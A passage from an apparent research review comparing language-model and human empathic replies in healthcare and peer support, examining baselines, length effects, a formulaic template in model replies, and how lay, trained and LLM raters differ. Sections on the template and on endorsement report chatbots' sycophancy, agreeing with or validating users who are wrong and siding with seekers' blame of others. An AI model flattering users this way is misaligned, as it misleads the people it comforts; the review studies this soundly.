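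The HEART benchmark has the widest gap between human baselines. On the same dialogues, ESConv's original replies won 11.2% of their comparisons and the best human writer's replies won 53.0%. A researcher who used only the original replies would conclude that people are very bad at writing emotional-support replies.

In healthcare, the closest thing to a natural baseline is a clinician answering a patient they know, but only two of the 15 studies in the healthcare review had clinicians reply to their own patients with access to their records. Dermatologists scored 0.99 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 in one, and GPT-4 scored 0.48 higher than the clinicians in the other. Both results are less favourable to the model than the review's average of 0.87 in the models' favour. The models' advantage was also smaller when questions came from private medical messages (a simple average of 0.60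 across seven pooled studies) than when they came from public forums (1.31 across five). With so few studies and such varied results, this difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if forum doctors are a weak baseline.

The psychologist Mark Thornton gives a more general reason why single writers tend to lose. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he compares a model's reply to the average of a crowd's guesses. In 1906, the statistician Francis Galton had hundreds of people at a livestock fair guess an animal's weight, and their average was closer than most of the individual guesses. An LLM learns from a huge number of human messages, and Thornton argues that this averages out the clumsy remarks and odd judgments that spoil many individual replies, which would mean that the usual study compares one person with a blend of many.

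If Thornton is right, models should beat most individual writers, but the best writers should be able to match them. HEART partly supports this, since its best human writer won slightly more than half of the comparisons. But GPT-5 ranked about 100 Elo points above the best human replies, and averaging ordinary human messages doesn't obviously explain that gap. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which could push replies beyond the average towards what raters like.

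### Where people matched or beat the models

The two healthcare studies in which humans came out ahead were both in dermatology. In one, doctors rated dermatologists' replies significantly more empathic than GPT-3.5's. Raters without medical training also favored the dermatologists, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other, coders counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in conversations. Dermatologists used more of them in total than Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, although the model expressed compassion more often. The researchers had not told the model to be empathic.

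Several other comparisons in the same review ended without a clear winner:

- ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model, did not differ significantly from doctors on questions about autism, while GPT-4 beat them on the same questions.
- ChatGPT's replies about breast reconstruction beat those of surgeons and other staff overall, but its brief replies taken alone did not.
- On questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease, patients who read the replies in Chinese saw no significant difference between GPT-4 and rheumatologists. Patients who read them in English clearly favoured GPT-4.

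In a rheumatology study that Ruben and colleagues cite, 17 patients rated the chatbot's and the doctors' answers about equally, but four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference. Neither this very small study nor the results above establish a tie.

Instructions can also remove a model's advantage. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write some replies with little empathic understanding, raters gave these 2.21, far below the research assistant's 3.41. Asking for a lot of empathy made no significant difference, apparently because GPT-4's ordinary replies already contained about as much as raters would reward.

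HEART gives the most specific account of what people still did better. Iyer and colleagues report that human writers were better at helping seekers see their situation differently, naming a tension in the conversation, and subtly changing their tone. The human advantage was clearest when the seeker was adversarial. A short reply to a sympathetic Reddit post hardly calls for these skills, so the typical comparison gives people little chance to show them.

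### Which models took part

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that are now old. Almost all the studies in the healthcare review tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-3.5's average lead over health professionals was 0.51, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 1.16, so it might have had no lead. GPT-4's was 1.03, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.35. The difference between the two models was not significant (P = 0.16). Even a recent paper can test an old model. Ruben and colleagues' December 2025 paper used chatbot replies that GPT-3.5 wrote for Ayers and colleagues' 2023 study.

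GPT-5, in HEART, is the newest model compared with people in the studies described here. Two studies from 2026 test later models but include no human replies. *What Users Cannot See* uses 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to compare ways of prompting the model. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others in simulated conversations, and the strongest models scored near the maximum on most measures when the seekers were not especially difficult.

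Much weaker models already beat most human baselines, so current ones would probably do so in the same kind of test. The size of their lead is harder to predict because raters may also change. Ruben and colleagues suggest that people may have rated the chatbot highly partly because their own doctors rarely use such phrases. If so, the lead could shrink as AI-written messages become common and the phrases lose their novelty.

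## How length, comprehensiveness and stock phrasing affect ratings

In most comparisons between people and models, the model writes more. Raters told Bai and colleagues that they tended to give higher scores to replies that were long and seemed comprehensive. A longer reply can score higher for several reasons, some of them good. But if raters simply like longer replies, part of the models' lead is an artefact, and a researcher could widen that lead just by telling the human writers to be brief.

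### Why a longer reply might score higher

Raters may score a reply higher just because it is longer. Six lines of text look more substantial than two, even if the last four repeat the first two. This is length bias in the strict sense, and it is a measurement error.

Longer replies may also offer more support. A reply that comforts, asks a question and suggests a practical step needs more words than one that only comforts. If practical suggestions can leave recipients better off and the one given is workable, the longer reply deserves its higher score.

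Raters may treat length as a sign of effort. A person might need ten minutes to write 200 words to a stranger, so a long reply from a person is decent evidence that the writer cared. A model can produce the same length in seconds, but raters in a blind comparison may still credit it with effort that wasn't made. It is debatable whether this is a bias. A rater who reports that a long reply seems caring is answering the question accurately, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model tried harder than the person.

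An experiment could separate the three explanations. Suppose a seeker writes: "I didn't get the job. That's three interviews this month and three rejections, and I don't know how to tell my husband." The researcher prepares three replies.

| Version | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | I'm sorry, that's hard news to get. It makes sense that you're dreading the conversation. | 15 |
| Padded | I'm so sorry, that's really hard news to get, and I'm truly sorry that you had to get it. It makes complete sense that you're dreading the conversation, and it's really very understandable that you feel that way about having to have it. | 43 |
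| Fuller | I'm sorry, that's hard news to get. It makes sense that you're dreading the conversation. Getting three interviews in a month means employers like your application. What worries you most about telling him? You could tell him tonight and leave plans for tomorrow. | 43 |

Suppose that raters score three replies: a short one, a padded one that offers the same sympathy and reassurance in more words, and a fuller one that has exactly as many words as the padded one but adds encouragement, a question and a suggestion. If the short reply gets 3.2 out of 5, the padded one 3.5 and the fuller one 4.1, then length would account for 0.3 of the fuller reply's 0.9 lead over the short one, and the added support for the other 0.6. The padded reply might also score below the short one, since padding is tedious to read, and then there would be no length bias to correct.

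The 0.3 could still be a response to apparent effort. To test this, the researcher could tell half the raters that every writer had to produce a reply of a set length. Those raters could no longer judge effort from length, so the 0.3 should shrink among them if it came from apparent effort, but not if raters simply like longer replies. The researcher would also need many seekers' messages and several versions of each reply, because any single padded reply may happen to be clumsy.

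Research on AI tutors gives a reason to analyse length separately from content. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding in the student's next message. With elaboration and emotional language held constant, however, each extra 100 words was associated with about 20% lower odds of understanding. The study did not vary length experimentally, so confused students may simply have received longer explanations. Still, content and length can evidently be related to success in opposite directions, and a simple correlation between length and success would hide this.

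### Comparisons in which the models wrote more

The best-known comparison has one of the largest differences in length. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's, generated in December 2022, averaged 211. Three health professionals, who were also co-authors of the paper, judged each pair without knowing who had written which answer. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgments, and rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

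Ayers and colleagues then looked only at the longer doctors' answers. The preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4% where the doctor had written more than the median, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter of doctors' answers. Because the longest quarter also belongs to the longer half, the trend is steeper than these figures suggest. If the groups are exactly a half and a quarter of the sample, subtraction gives the following picture:

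| Doctors' answers | Judgments that favoured the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Shorter half | about 86% |
| Third quarter by length | about 81% |
| Longest quarter | 62% |

The doctors who wrote the longest answers did much better with raters than the rest. But the longest quarter of doctors' answers starts at only about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168. The chatbot usually wrote far more than even these doctors, so we can't tell from the data how the two would compare at equal length. The doctors also chose how much to write, and one who writes 150 words has probably thought harder about the patient too, so length alone may not explain why longer answers did better.

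Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have mistaken length for empathy. In July 2026, Quartz went further and attributed the chatbot's advantage to the length of its responses. The study doesn't establish that, and in one of its published examples, two of the three judges preferred the doctor's much shorter answer. The patient had asked about a cough that had lasted three or four weeks. The doctor suggested a decongestant, warned about its after-effects and raised the possibility of mild asthma, while the chatbot recommended fluids, a humidifier and good hygiene.

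Ruben and colleagues had students code 65 of these exchanges and found support for both comprehensiveness and effort as explanations. The chatbot's answers seemed less rushed and scored higher on 10 of the 13 coded features. The gap was widest for personalised, active listening (d = 1.57) and collaborative language (1.56), and narrower for validation (0.79) and reassurance (0.44). The students were told to consider how often a feature appeared as well as how strongly, so a longer answer had more chances to score. Among the chatbot's answers, those that seemed unhurried and collaborative received higher empathy ratings, as did those with more validation, reassurance and listening.

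Showing the answers side by side may also have exaggerated the difference. The health professionals, who saw both answers at once, rated the chatbot 1.5 points higher for empathy on a five-point scale. Ruben and colleagues' participants each read a single answer, and the gap was 0.65. Those participants were also laypeople, so the format may not explain the smaller gap, but seeing a 50-word answer next to a 200-word one does make the difference in length more obvious.

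*Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) links length to ratings more directly, though with weaker data. Thirty people rated replies to nine scenarios, such as telling a patient that a blood sample is missing and the hospital needs another. The January 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Claude both averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, while health professionals averaged 2.6. In a regression, length accounted for about 48% of the variation in scores. Muthukumar's first recommendation is to offer thorough responses.

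The regression can't support that recommendation because the two groups of writers differ in more than length, which is also the problem with the correlation in Bai and colleagues' study. The published lengths are also unreliable. For a scenario about a cancelled trip, a table gives the average difference between the AI and human replies as 37 characters, but the article prints the human reply and Claude's, and these differ in length by more than 200.

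The printed replies are more informative than the regression. In a scenario about explaining a difficult concept, the professional wrote 32 words and scored 3.0, while Claude wrote 49 and scored 4.2. The professional began, "I think that you are struggling with this concept." Claude began, "I know this can be a tricky idea to grasp," which attributes the difficulty to the idea rather than the listener and takes no more words. The lowest-scoring reply, at 1.9, told the patient that the blood sample had clotted, although in the scenario it was lost. The professionals spent 8 to 15 minutes on all nine replies, or less than two minutes on each.

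Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *EmPO*, came closer to a real experiment by changing the length of one model's replies. They had Zephyr-7B, a small open model, continue short conversations from the EmpatheticDialogues dataset. Its replies averaged 152 characters, compared with 65 for the original human replies. They then told the model to be brief and capped its output, which reduced the average to 75. Raters who had studied psychology or social work scored the replies from 0 to 100 on four qualities.

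| Quality | Full-length model replies compared with human ones (d) | Shortened model replies compared with human ones (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the emotion | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Appropriateness to the situation | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Naturalness | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Engagingness | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Halving the length of the model's replies removed most of its lead on three of the qualities and about half of its lead on appropriateness. Because the same model wrote both the longer and the shorter replies, this is the best evidence here that length, or something that comes with it, raises ratings.

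Shortening the replies still doesn't isolate the effect of word count. A reply of 152 characters has perhaps 28 words, and cutting it to 14 usually means dropping a sentence that may have held a question or a reference to what the seeker had said. The shortened replies also used less specific vocabulary, and only 92% of them were unique, compared with nearly all of the full-length ones. Sotolar and colleagues report that only some of the rated qualities correlated with length. Another version of the model, which they had trained on pairs of better and worse replies, averaged 63 characters and scored slightly above the human replies on all four qualities (d = 0.14 to 0.32). Most of the smaller differences in the study are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

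People don't always want longer replies, however. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. The doctors' answers averaged 2.4 and the models' 3.4. The patients also found the models' answers more empathetic (4.1 against 3.2), but apparently would have liked them a little shorter. In *SENSE-7* (2025), which collected ratings during whole conversations, the model with the longest replies did not get the highest ratings.

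Newer models still write longer replies than people do. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini 100 questions from a telehealth website, and both wrote more than the doctors had.

### Shorter model replies that still scored higher

Models can keep their lead over people without writing longer replies. They did so when Howe and colleagues and Lee and colleagues held replies from both to similar lengths, and even in the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, where the people often wrote more than the models.

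| Writer | Average words | Tactics per reply | Different tactics per reply | Empathy rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers with a psychology background | 234 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 4.20 |

Llama's replies were 87 words shorter than the freelancers' on average, yet raters gave them 0.43 points more. Length made little difference among the models either. GPT-4 Turbo, which exceeded its 150-word limit, wrote about 60% more than Llama and scored almost the same. Length may matter most when replies are very short, which would reconcile this with Sotolar and colleagues' result. Going from 14 words to 28 may make room for a second thought, but a 147-word reply already has room for several.

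These are averages, and nobody matched individual replies by length. The freelancers' replies varied much more in length than Llama's, with a standard deviation of 141 words compared with 34. Some freelancers must have written much less than Llama, and a few very long replies could have raised their average. If raters marked the short replies down and gave little extra credit for the long ones, length could still explain part of the gap. Comparing human and model replies of similar length to the same post would show whether it does.

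Comprehensiveness doesn't explain the ratings any better here. The "tactics" in the table are types of supportive move, much like ESConv's strategies, and the freelancers used as many different ones as the models did. But the models switched tactics more often, every 14 or 15 words compared with about every 19 for the freelancers, calculated by dividing words by tactics.

Longer replies can also be rated lower. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, doctors outperformed ChatGPT at advising on medicines, although the median chatbot answer had 186 words and the doctors' had 77. Accuracy matters more in that task than in comforting someone. The comparison was also meant to be blind, but the evaluators recognised almost every chatbot answer as AI-written.

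Statistical adjustment for length has given a less clear answer. *When ELIZA meets therapists* compares ChatGPT's replies to couple-therapy scenarios with therapists' replies. In one analysis, software scored the emotional content of the text. After adjustment for length and for the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns, the difference in empathy shrank to d = 0.25, with an interval from −0.73 to 1.18, wide enough to allow a large advantage for either ChatGPT or the therapists. The adjustment may also remove part of a real difference in empathy, since a reply that names more feelings will contain more adjectives.

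### The template in models' replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues offer a different explanation for the models' high ratings. They propose that models have learned a particular arrangement of supportive moves that people like, and that the models use it almost every time. To look for this arrangement, they defined ten tactics that a reader can identify in the text. The examples below are invented replies to the seeker with three rejections.

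| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | gives their own reaction | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | V | treats the feeling as normal or reasonable | "Anyone would be upset." |
| Paraphrasing | P | restates the seeker's situation or feelings | "You've had a rough month." |
| Empowerment | E | praises the seeker's strength or ability | "You're clearly good at this." |
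| Reappraisal | R | offers another way to see the situation | "They may have had an internal candidate." |
| Advice | A | suggests something to do | "You could ask for feedback." |
| Information | I | gives facts or resources | "Hiring often slows in summer." |
| Self-disclosure | – | mentions a similar experience | "I was out of work for a year." |
| Assistance | – | offers to help personally | "Send me your CV and I'll read it." |
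| Questioning | – | asks about the situation or feelings | "Does he know you had an interview?" |

Three people tagged the tactics in each reply phrase by phrase, so one sentence could contain several. When the same tactic occurred several times in a row, they counted it once. Each reply then became a string of letters showing the order of its tactics. For example, a reply that expresses sympathy, restates the problem and then gives advice is XPA.

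The researchers described the common strings with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. Their longest template is:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", `?` means the preceding item is optional, and `+` means it appears one or more times. A matching reply may open with a reaction such as "I'm so sorry". It then paraphrases and validates, in any order, and may add encouragement or another reaction. The rest alternates between a practical part (advice, information and more paraphrasing) and an emotional part (validation, reactions, encouragement and reappraisal).

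Here is an invented reply that follows the template almost to the end.

| Phrase | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry to hear that. | X | `X?` |
| You've had three rejections in a month, | P | `[PV]+` |
| and it makes sense that | V | `[PV]+` |
| you're dreading telling your husband. | P | `[PV]+` |
| You've shown real strength. | E | `[XE]?` |
| You could tell him this evening, | A | `[AIP]+` |
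| since bad news is often easier to share early. | I | `[AIP]+` |
| Three rejections don't make you a failure. | R | `[VXER]+` |
| It might also help to ask the interviewers for feedback. | A | `[AIP]+` |
| Many will give it on request. | I | `[AIP]+` |
| This bad run will pass, | R | `[VXER]+` |
| and you've got this! | E | `[VXER]+` |
| For tonight, take a break from applications. | A | `[AIP]+` |
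| I'm here if you want to talk. | Assistance | none |

The template covers 13 of the 14 tactics, or 93% of the reply. But a reply that begins, "I was out of work for a year and hid it from my wife for weeks," opens with self-disclosure, which the template doesn't include. The whole reply therefore counts as a non-match, even if everything after that sentence follows the template.

Gueorguieva and colleagues report the share of replies that match the template and the average share of a matching reply that the template covers. Shorter replies also count as matches if they end partway through the template. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of an average reply that the template accounts for.

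| Writer | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply covered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | | |
| Freelancers | 40.3% | 81.7% | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% | 83% |
| *Second study* | | | |
| Redditors | 6.4% | 90.3% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% | 49% |

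The second study is the fairer test of the template. The researchers had built the template from the first study's replies, so it was likely to fit them well. In the second study, they applied it unchanged to replies to 1,000 other Reddit posts. It fitted two of the three newer models less well, but it still fitted the models' replies far better than the Redditors' replies.

The template allows more variation than it appears to, though, because the sets `[AIP]` and `[VXER]` together contain all seven letters. After the opening, the seven tactics can come in any order, as long as the reply doesn't switch between the practical and the emotional part more than four times. In effect, the template requires an opening that paraphrases or validates and soon moves on to something practical or more paraphrasing, with no personal story, offer of help or question along the way. This may be why it still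 fits newer models that give less advice, since paraphrasing can fill the same place. Advice appeared in 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies and 55% of GPT-4o's.

Models and people also open their replies differently. The template's first four elements alone match about 90% of the replies from the first three models, 61% of the freelancers' and 12% of the Redditors'. Many Redditors' replies probably don't match because they start with a personal story.

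The tags behind these figures are imperfect. On a test set of 100 replies, turning one coder's string of tactics into another's took an average of 3.7 changes, in strings about 10.6 letters long. In the second study, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the tagging. Compared with human tags, its F1 score was 0.70 overall but only 0.45 for reappraisal, where 1 would mean no missed or wrong tags. Errors of this size could easily move a model's figure by several points, but they are unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between 6% and 60%.

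Models rarely used the three tactics that the template leaves out. In the first study, 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained a question, compared with 11% of Llama's and 1% of Qwen's. Offers of personal help were about as rare. No model described an experience of its own, which would have been false because models have no such experiences. The lack of questions may be due more to the set-up, since the researchers asked for a single response to a post and nobody would have answered a question. In Bai and colleagues' study, where the reply continued a conversation, DeepSeek-R1 asked many questions.

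It is unclear whether raters like the template itself. Gueorguieva and colleagues call it well-liked because models use it and raters prefer models' replies, but those replies also share other traits, such as fluent and tidy prose. A more direct test, using the researchers' own data, would be to check whether the roughly 117 of the freelancers' 290 replies that match the template scored higher than the other 173. An even better test would have one model write two replies of equal length to each post, one that follows the template and one that doesn't.

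One experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues offers some indirect support for the idea. GPT-4's higher compassion ratings were partly explained by how much raters thought its replies conveyed understanding, validation and care. An opening that paraphrases and validates would convey at least the first two. But the same raters gave both sets of scores, so a good overall impression of a reply could have raised both.

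### When the formula repeats

The raters in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study each read four to eight replies, some from people and some from models, so they had little chance to notice a formula in the models' replies. Someone who writes to a chatbot every evening will see that formula far more often.

Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, measured how alike such replies are. They collected 24,114 Reddit posts about mental health with 138,758 human replies, and had GPT-4 Turbo, Llama and Mistral answer the same posts. They then represented each reply as a point in a mathematical space, with similar meanings close together. GPT-4 Turbo's replies lay 57% closer to their common centre than the human replies did to theirs. They also found that the same advice, such as seeing a therapist or joining a support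 group, came up under many posts. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were also about 21% closer in meaning to the posts they answered. Each reply fits its post well, and readers notice the sameness only when they read many replies together, which raters of single replies never do.

Zephyr's replies in Sotolar and colleagues' study also repeated the same opening words. Across about 2,500 conversations, the model's full-length replies began with 31 different words, while the human replies began with 370.

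Formulaic replies may lose their appeal as readers tire of them. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the models' replies as "clichéd", with a cadence that nobody notices the first few times but that becomes obvious after many conversations. Ruben and colleagues suspect that novelty was part of the chatbot's appeal. If so, repetition would reduce that too.

Validation may lose its value once the reader knows that it always comes. If a friend says "that makes sense" 80% of the time when your reaction is reasonable and 20% of the time when it isn't, hearing it multiplies the odds that your reaction is reasonable by 4 (80/20). If a chatbot says it 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, hearing it multiplies the odds by only 1.06, so you learn almost nothing. These percentages are invented, but in the first study between 90% and 96% of each model's replies contained validation.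 A rater who reads only one reply can't know whether the writer would have said the same to anyone.

Gueorguieva and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong. A model that responds in the same way to every kind of situation ignores some differences between situations, sometimes including the fact that the seeker has behaved badly. People tend to prefer sycophantic models, so this fault can raise a reply's rating.

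None of this proves that ratings fall with repetition. People also comfort each other with set phrases, and few mourners object to hearing "I'm sorry for your loss" again. Sotolar and colleagues showed many of their raters five replies in a row from the same model, and the raters still liked Zephyr's full-length replies best. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might also learn to leave out advice for a user who hates it. Habit could even make people like the formula more. Gueorguieva and colleagues wonder whether people will come to expect the same pattern from their friends.

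A researcher could test this by giving the same seekers a reply every day for two weeks. Half would always receive the template, and the other half would receive varied replies of the same length. The researcher would then compare how each group's ratings change between the first day and the last.

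## How lay raters, trained raters and LLM judges differ

If models validate seekers who are in the wrong, and people like the replies anyway, the people rating those replies may not notice the fault. Lay raters, who have no relevant training, can report how a reply comes across to an ordinary reader. Trained raters, such as counsellors, can also look for particular behaviours, like premature advice. An LLM judge can apply the same written instructions to thousands of replies. None of them can tell from the text alone whether a reply helped the seeker.

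### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Researchers usually defend their ratings by reporting how well the raters agree. Some agreement is necessary, because ratings that vary at random can't measure anything, but raters can also agree because they are all measuring the wrong thing. Two people who judged empathy by counting words would reach a kappa of 1 while measuring only length.

Poor agreement between individual raters is less damaging if the researcher averages enough of them. If r is the reliability of a single rater (the ICC), the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

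reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between raters is 0.29, ten raters are enough for a reliability of 0.80, but if it is 0.08, it takes 46. Averaging only removes errors that differ from one rater to the next, so if most people mistake flattery for understanding, flattering replies will still score too high for understanding however many raters are added.

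In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), human raters agreed with each other on 72.9% of yes-or-no codes related to sycophancy, while an LLM agreed with the humans on 79.0%. This can happen if the LLM makes fewer mistakes than the people. If every code has a right answer and all mistakes are independent, two people who are each right 84% of the time will agree on about 73% of codes, including some they both get wrong. An LLM that is right 93% of the time will agree with either of them on about 79%. But if the LLM and the people tend to miss the same polite flattery, the same percentages could arise when all of them are much less accurate.

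### Comfort with and without endorsement

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues tested whether raters notice when a comforting reply also endorses the seeker's view of events. They took nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice and had GPT-5.6 answer each three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the roughly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours. The judge decided whether each behaviour was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. A factor analysis, which finds behaviours that tend to occur together, sorted the nine into three groups.

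| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies with each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | validating feelings, calming the person, affirming their worth | 80–93% |
| Reframe | offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disputing a judgment of blame | 68–85% |
| Endorse | treating the seeker's interpretation as fact, agreeing about who is to blame, intensifying the emotion | 19–40% |

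GPT-5.6 was more soothing when given a role than with no role, by 0.35 standard deviations as a friend and 0.48 as a therapist. The therapist role also increased reframing by 0.22 and reduced endorsement by 0.10, while the friend role reduced reframing by 0.08 and increased endorsement by 0.21. With length held constant, the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist grew to 0.43, but the gap in soothing was no longer reliable.

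An invented example shows why the distinction is easy to miss. A seeker writes, "My sister had a birthday dinner and invited everyone except me. She wanted to humiliate me." Each of the two replies below has 23 words and was scored by hand with the study's rubric.

| Reply | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry. It makes sense that being left out hurt you. She did it just to humiliate you, and that was cruel. | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
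| I'm so sorry. It makes sense that being left out hurt you. She may have assumed you couldn't come. Could you ask her? | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A group's score is the average of its three behaviours, with 0 for any that are absent. Both replies treat the hurt as understandable, which earns 3 for validation. Neither calms the seeker or affirms their worth, so both average 1.0 for soothing. The endorsing reply states the sister's motive as a fact (3) and calls her conduct cruel (2), which gives 5/3, or 1.7. The reframing reply suggests a specific alternative explanation (3), which gives 3/3, or 1.0.

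Someone rating only warmth would have little reason to prefer either reply, but a person rating helpfulness might well choose the endorsing one because it takes the seeker's side.

### What the lay raters missed

Chi and colleagues recruited two raters from a university's counselling programme, who coded 60 of the replies without knowing which role GPT-5.6 had played. They also recruited 94 US adults online as lay raters. Each read one post and its three replies, without knowing that a model had written them, and looked for the same nine behaviours using a simplified rubric. About three lay raters rated each of the 90 replies in this part.

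| Agreement | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lay raters (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Two trained raters (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average with trained average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen with trained average (weighted kappa) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude with trained average (weighted kappa) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen with Claude (weighted kappa) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

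Lay raters seem to notice soothing more readily than they notice that a reply has taken sides. The researchers measured detection on the cases where both trained raters had marked a behaviour as present. A majority of lay raters detected 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement (60%). When both trained raters had marked an endorsing behaviour as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay majority detected 86% of soothing, but also reported it in 41% of the cases where both trained raters had found none.

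The lay raters also scored each reply for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 with no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat friend and therapist as equivalent if they differed by less than half a point. The difference was 0.10 (90% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.27), well within that limit. The raters guessed the right role 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, mostly because they recognised the therapist.

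### How far to trust that result

The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement too. Their kappa of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so their true agreement could be anywhere from negligible to quite good. Counting only the cases both raters marked gives a more reliable standard but leaves just 30 cases. Each case is one behaviour, so a single reply can supply up to three. The interval around the 60% detection rate runs from 42% to 75%, which includes the 67% that lay raters achieved for reframing, so the study can't establish that endorsement is harder to spot than reframing.

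Part of the disagreement may come from the rubric. For one endorsing behaviour, raters first decide whether the reply presents a claim about someone's motives "as fact rather than as the client's view". A reply that says "so to you, it felt deliberate" should get a no. But raters who answer yes then choose a level, and the weakest level describes this kind of reply. The sample answer in the LLM judges' instructions also gives such a reply that level. Two careful people could easily resolve the contradiction differently.

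The equal helpfulness ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the friend and therapist replies differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations in endorsement, and many replies in both roles endorsed nothing. The average ratings for the two roles might have been close even if raters strongly liked or disliked endorsement. Comparing the helpfulness ratings of strongly endorsing replies with those of replies that endorsed nothing, whatever the role, would be more informative.

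Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement can also be right. If the sister in the example had told a cousin that she wanted to humiliate the seeker, the endorsing reply would be accurate, and the reframing reply would ask the seeker to doubt something they had good reason to believe. A trained rater who reads the same two sentences has no better way of knowing what the sister intended. Chi and colleagues think endorsement could plausibly keep a person angry or distressed, but they didn't measure any harm. They looked only at first replies and didn't follow the people who wrote the posts.

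People can recognise excessive agreement, at least when it is strong and they are asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), human raters using a questionnaire designed to measure sycophancy gave higher scores to models set up to be sycophantic than to models set up not to be. Lay raters may therefore miss excessive agreement in ordinary replies mainly because it is mild, or because they are asked only about helpfulness.

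### Trained raters do not share one standard

Raters with a background in psychology, like Bai and colleagues', can still disagree about a reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They spent 90 minutes aligning their standards beforehand but still agreed little, with ICCs from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities (0.20 for empathy and validation).

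The lowest figure was for how well a reply made clear the limits of AI support. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, and explained afterwards that only replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI deserved a high mark. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. If one gives a reply a 4 and the other gives it a 2, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

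Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than careless rating. The interviews support this, but with only three psychiatrists it is hard to tell a clinical philosophy from a personal habit. ICCs also fall when the replies are of similar quality, and the average deviation between the psychiatrists was only about half a point on the five-point scale.

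The counselling raters in *What Users Cannot See* did much better on soothing (0.80), probably because their task was easier. They looked for specific behaviours in replies to mostly ordinary problems, whereas the psychiatrists had to judge how good a reply was, sometimes when a life was at stake.

Trained raters don't necessarily prefer human replies. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated Gemini's answers higher than human therapists' answers on all six qualities, much as lay participants had. The study collected only 23 therapist responses, but they are a reason not to assume that models outscore people only because lay raters lack training.

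### Peer supporters and professionals on the same conversations

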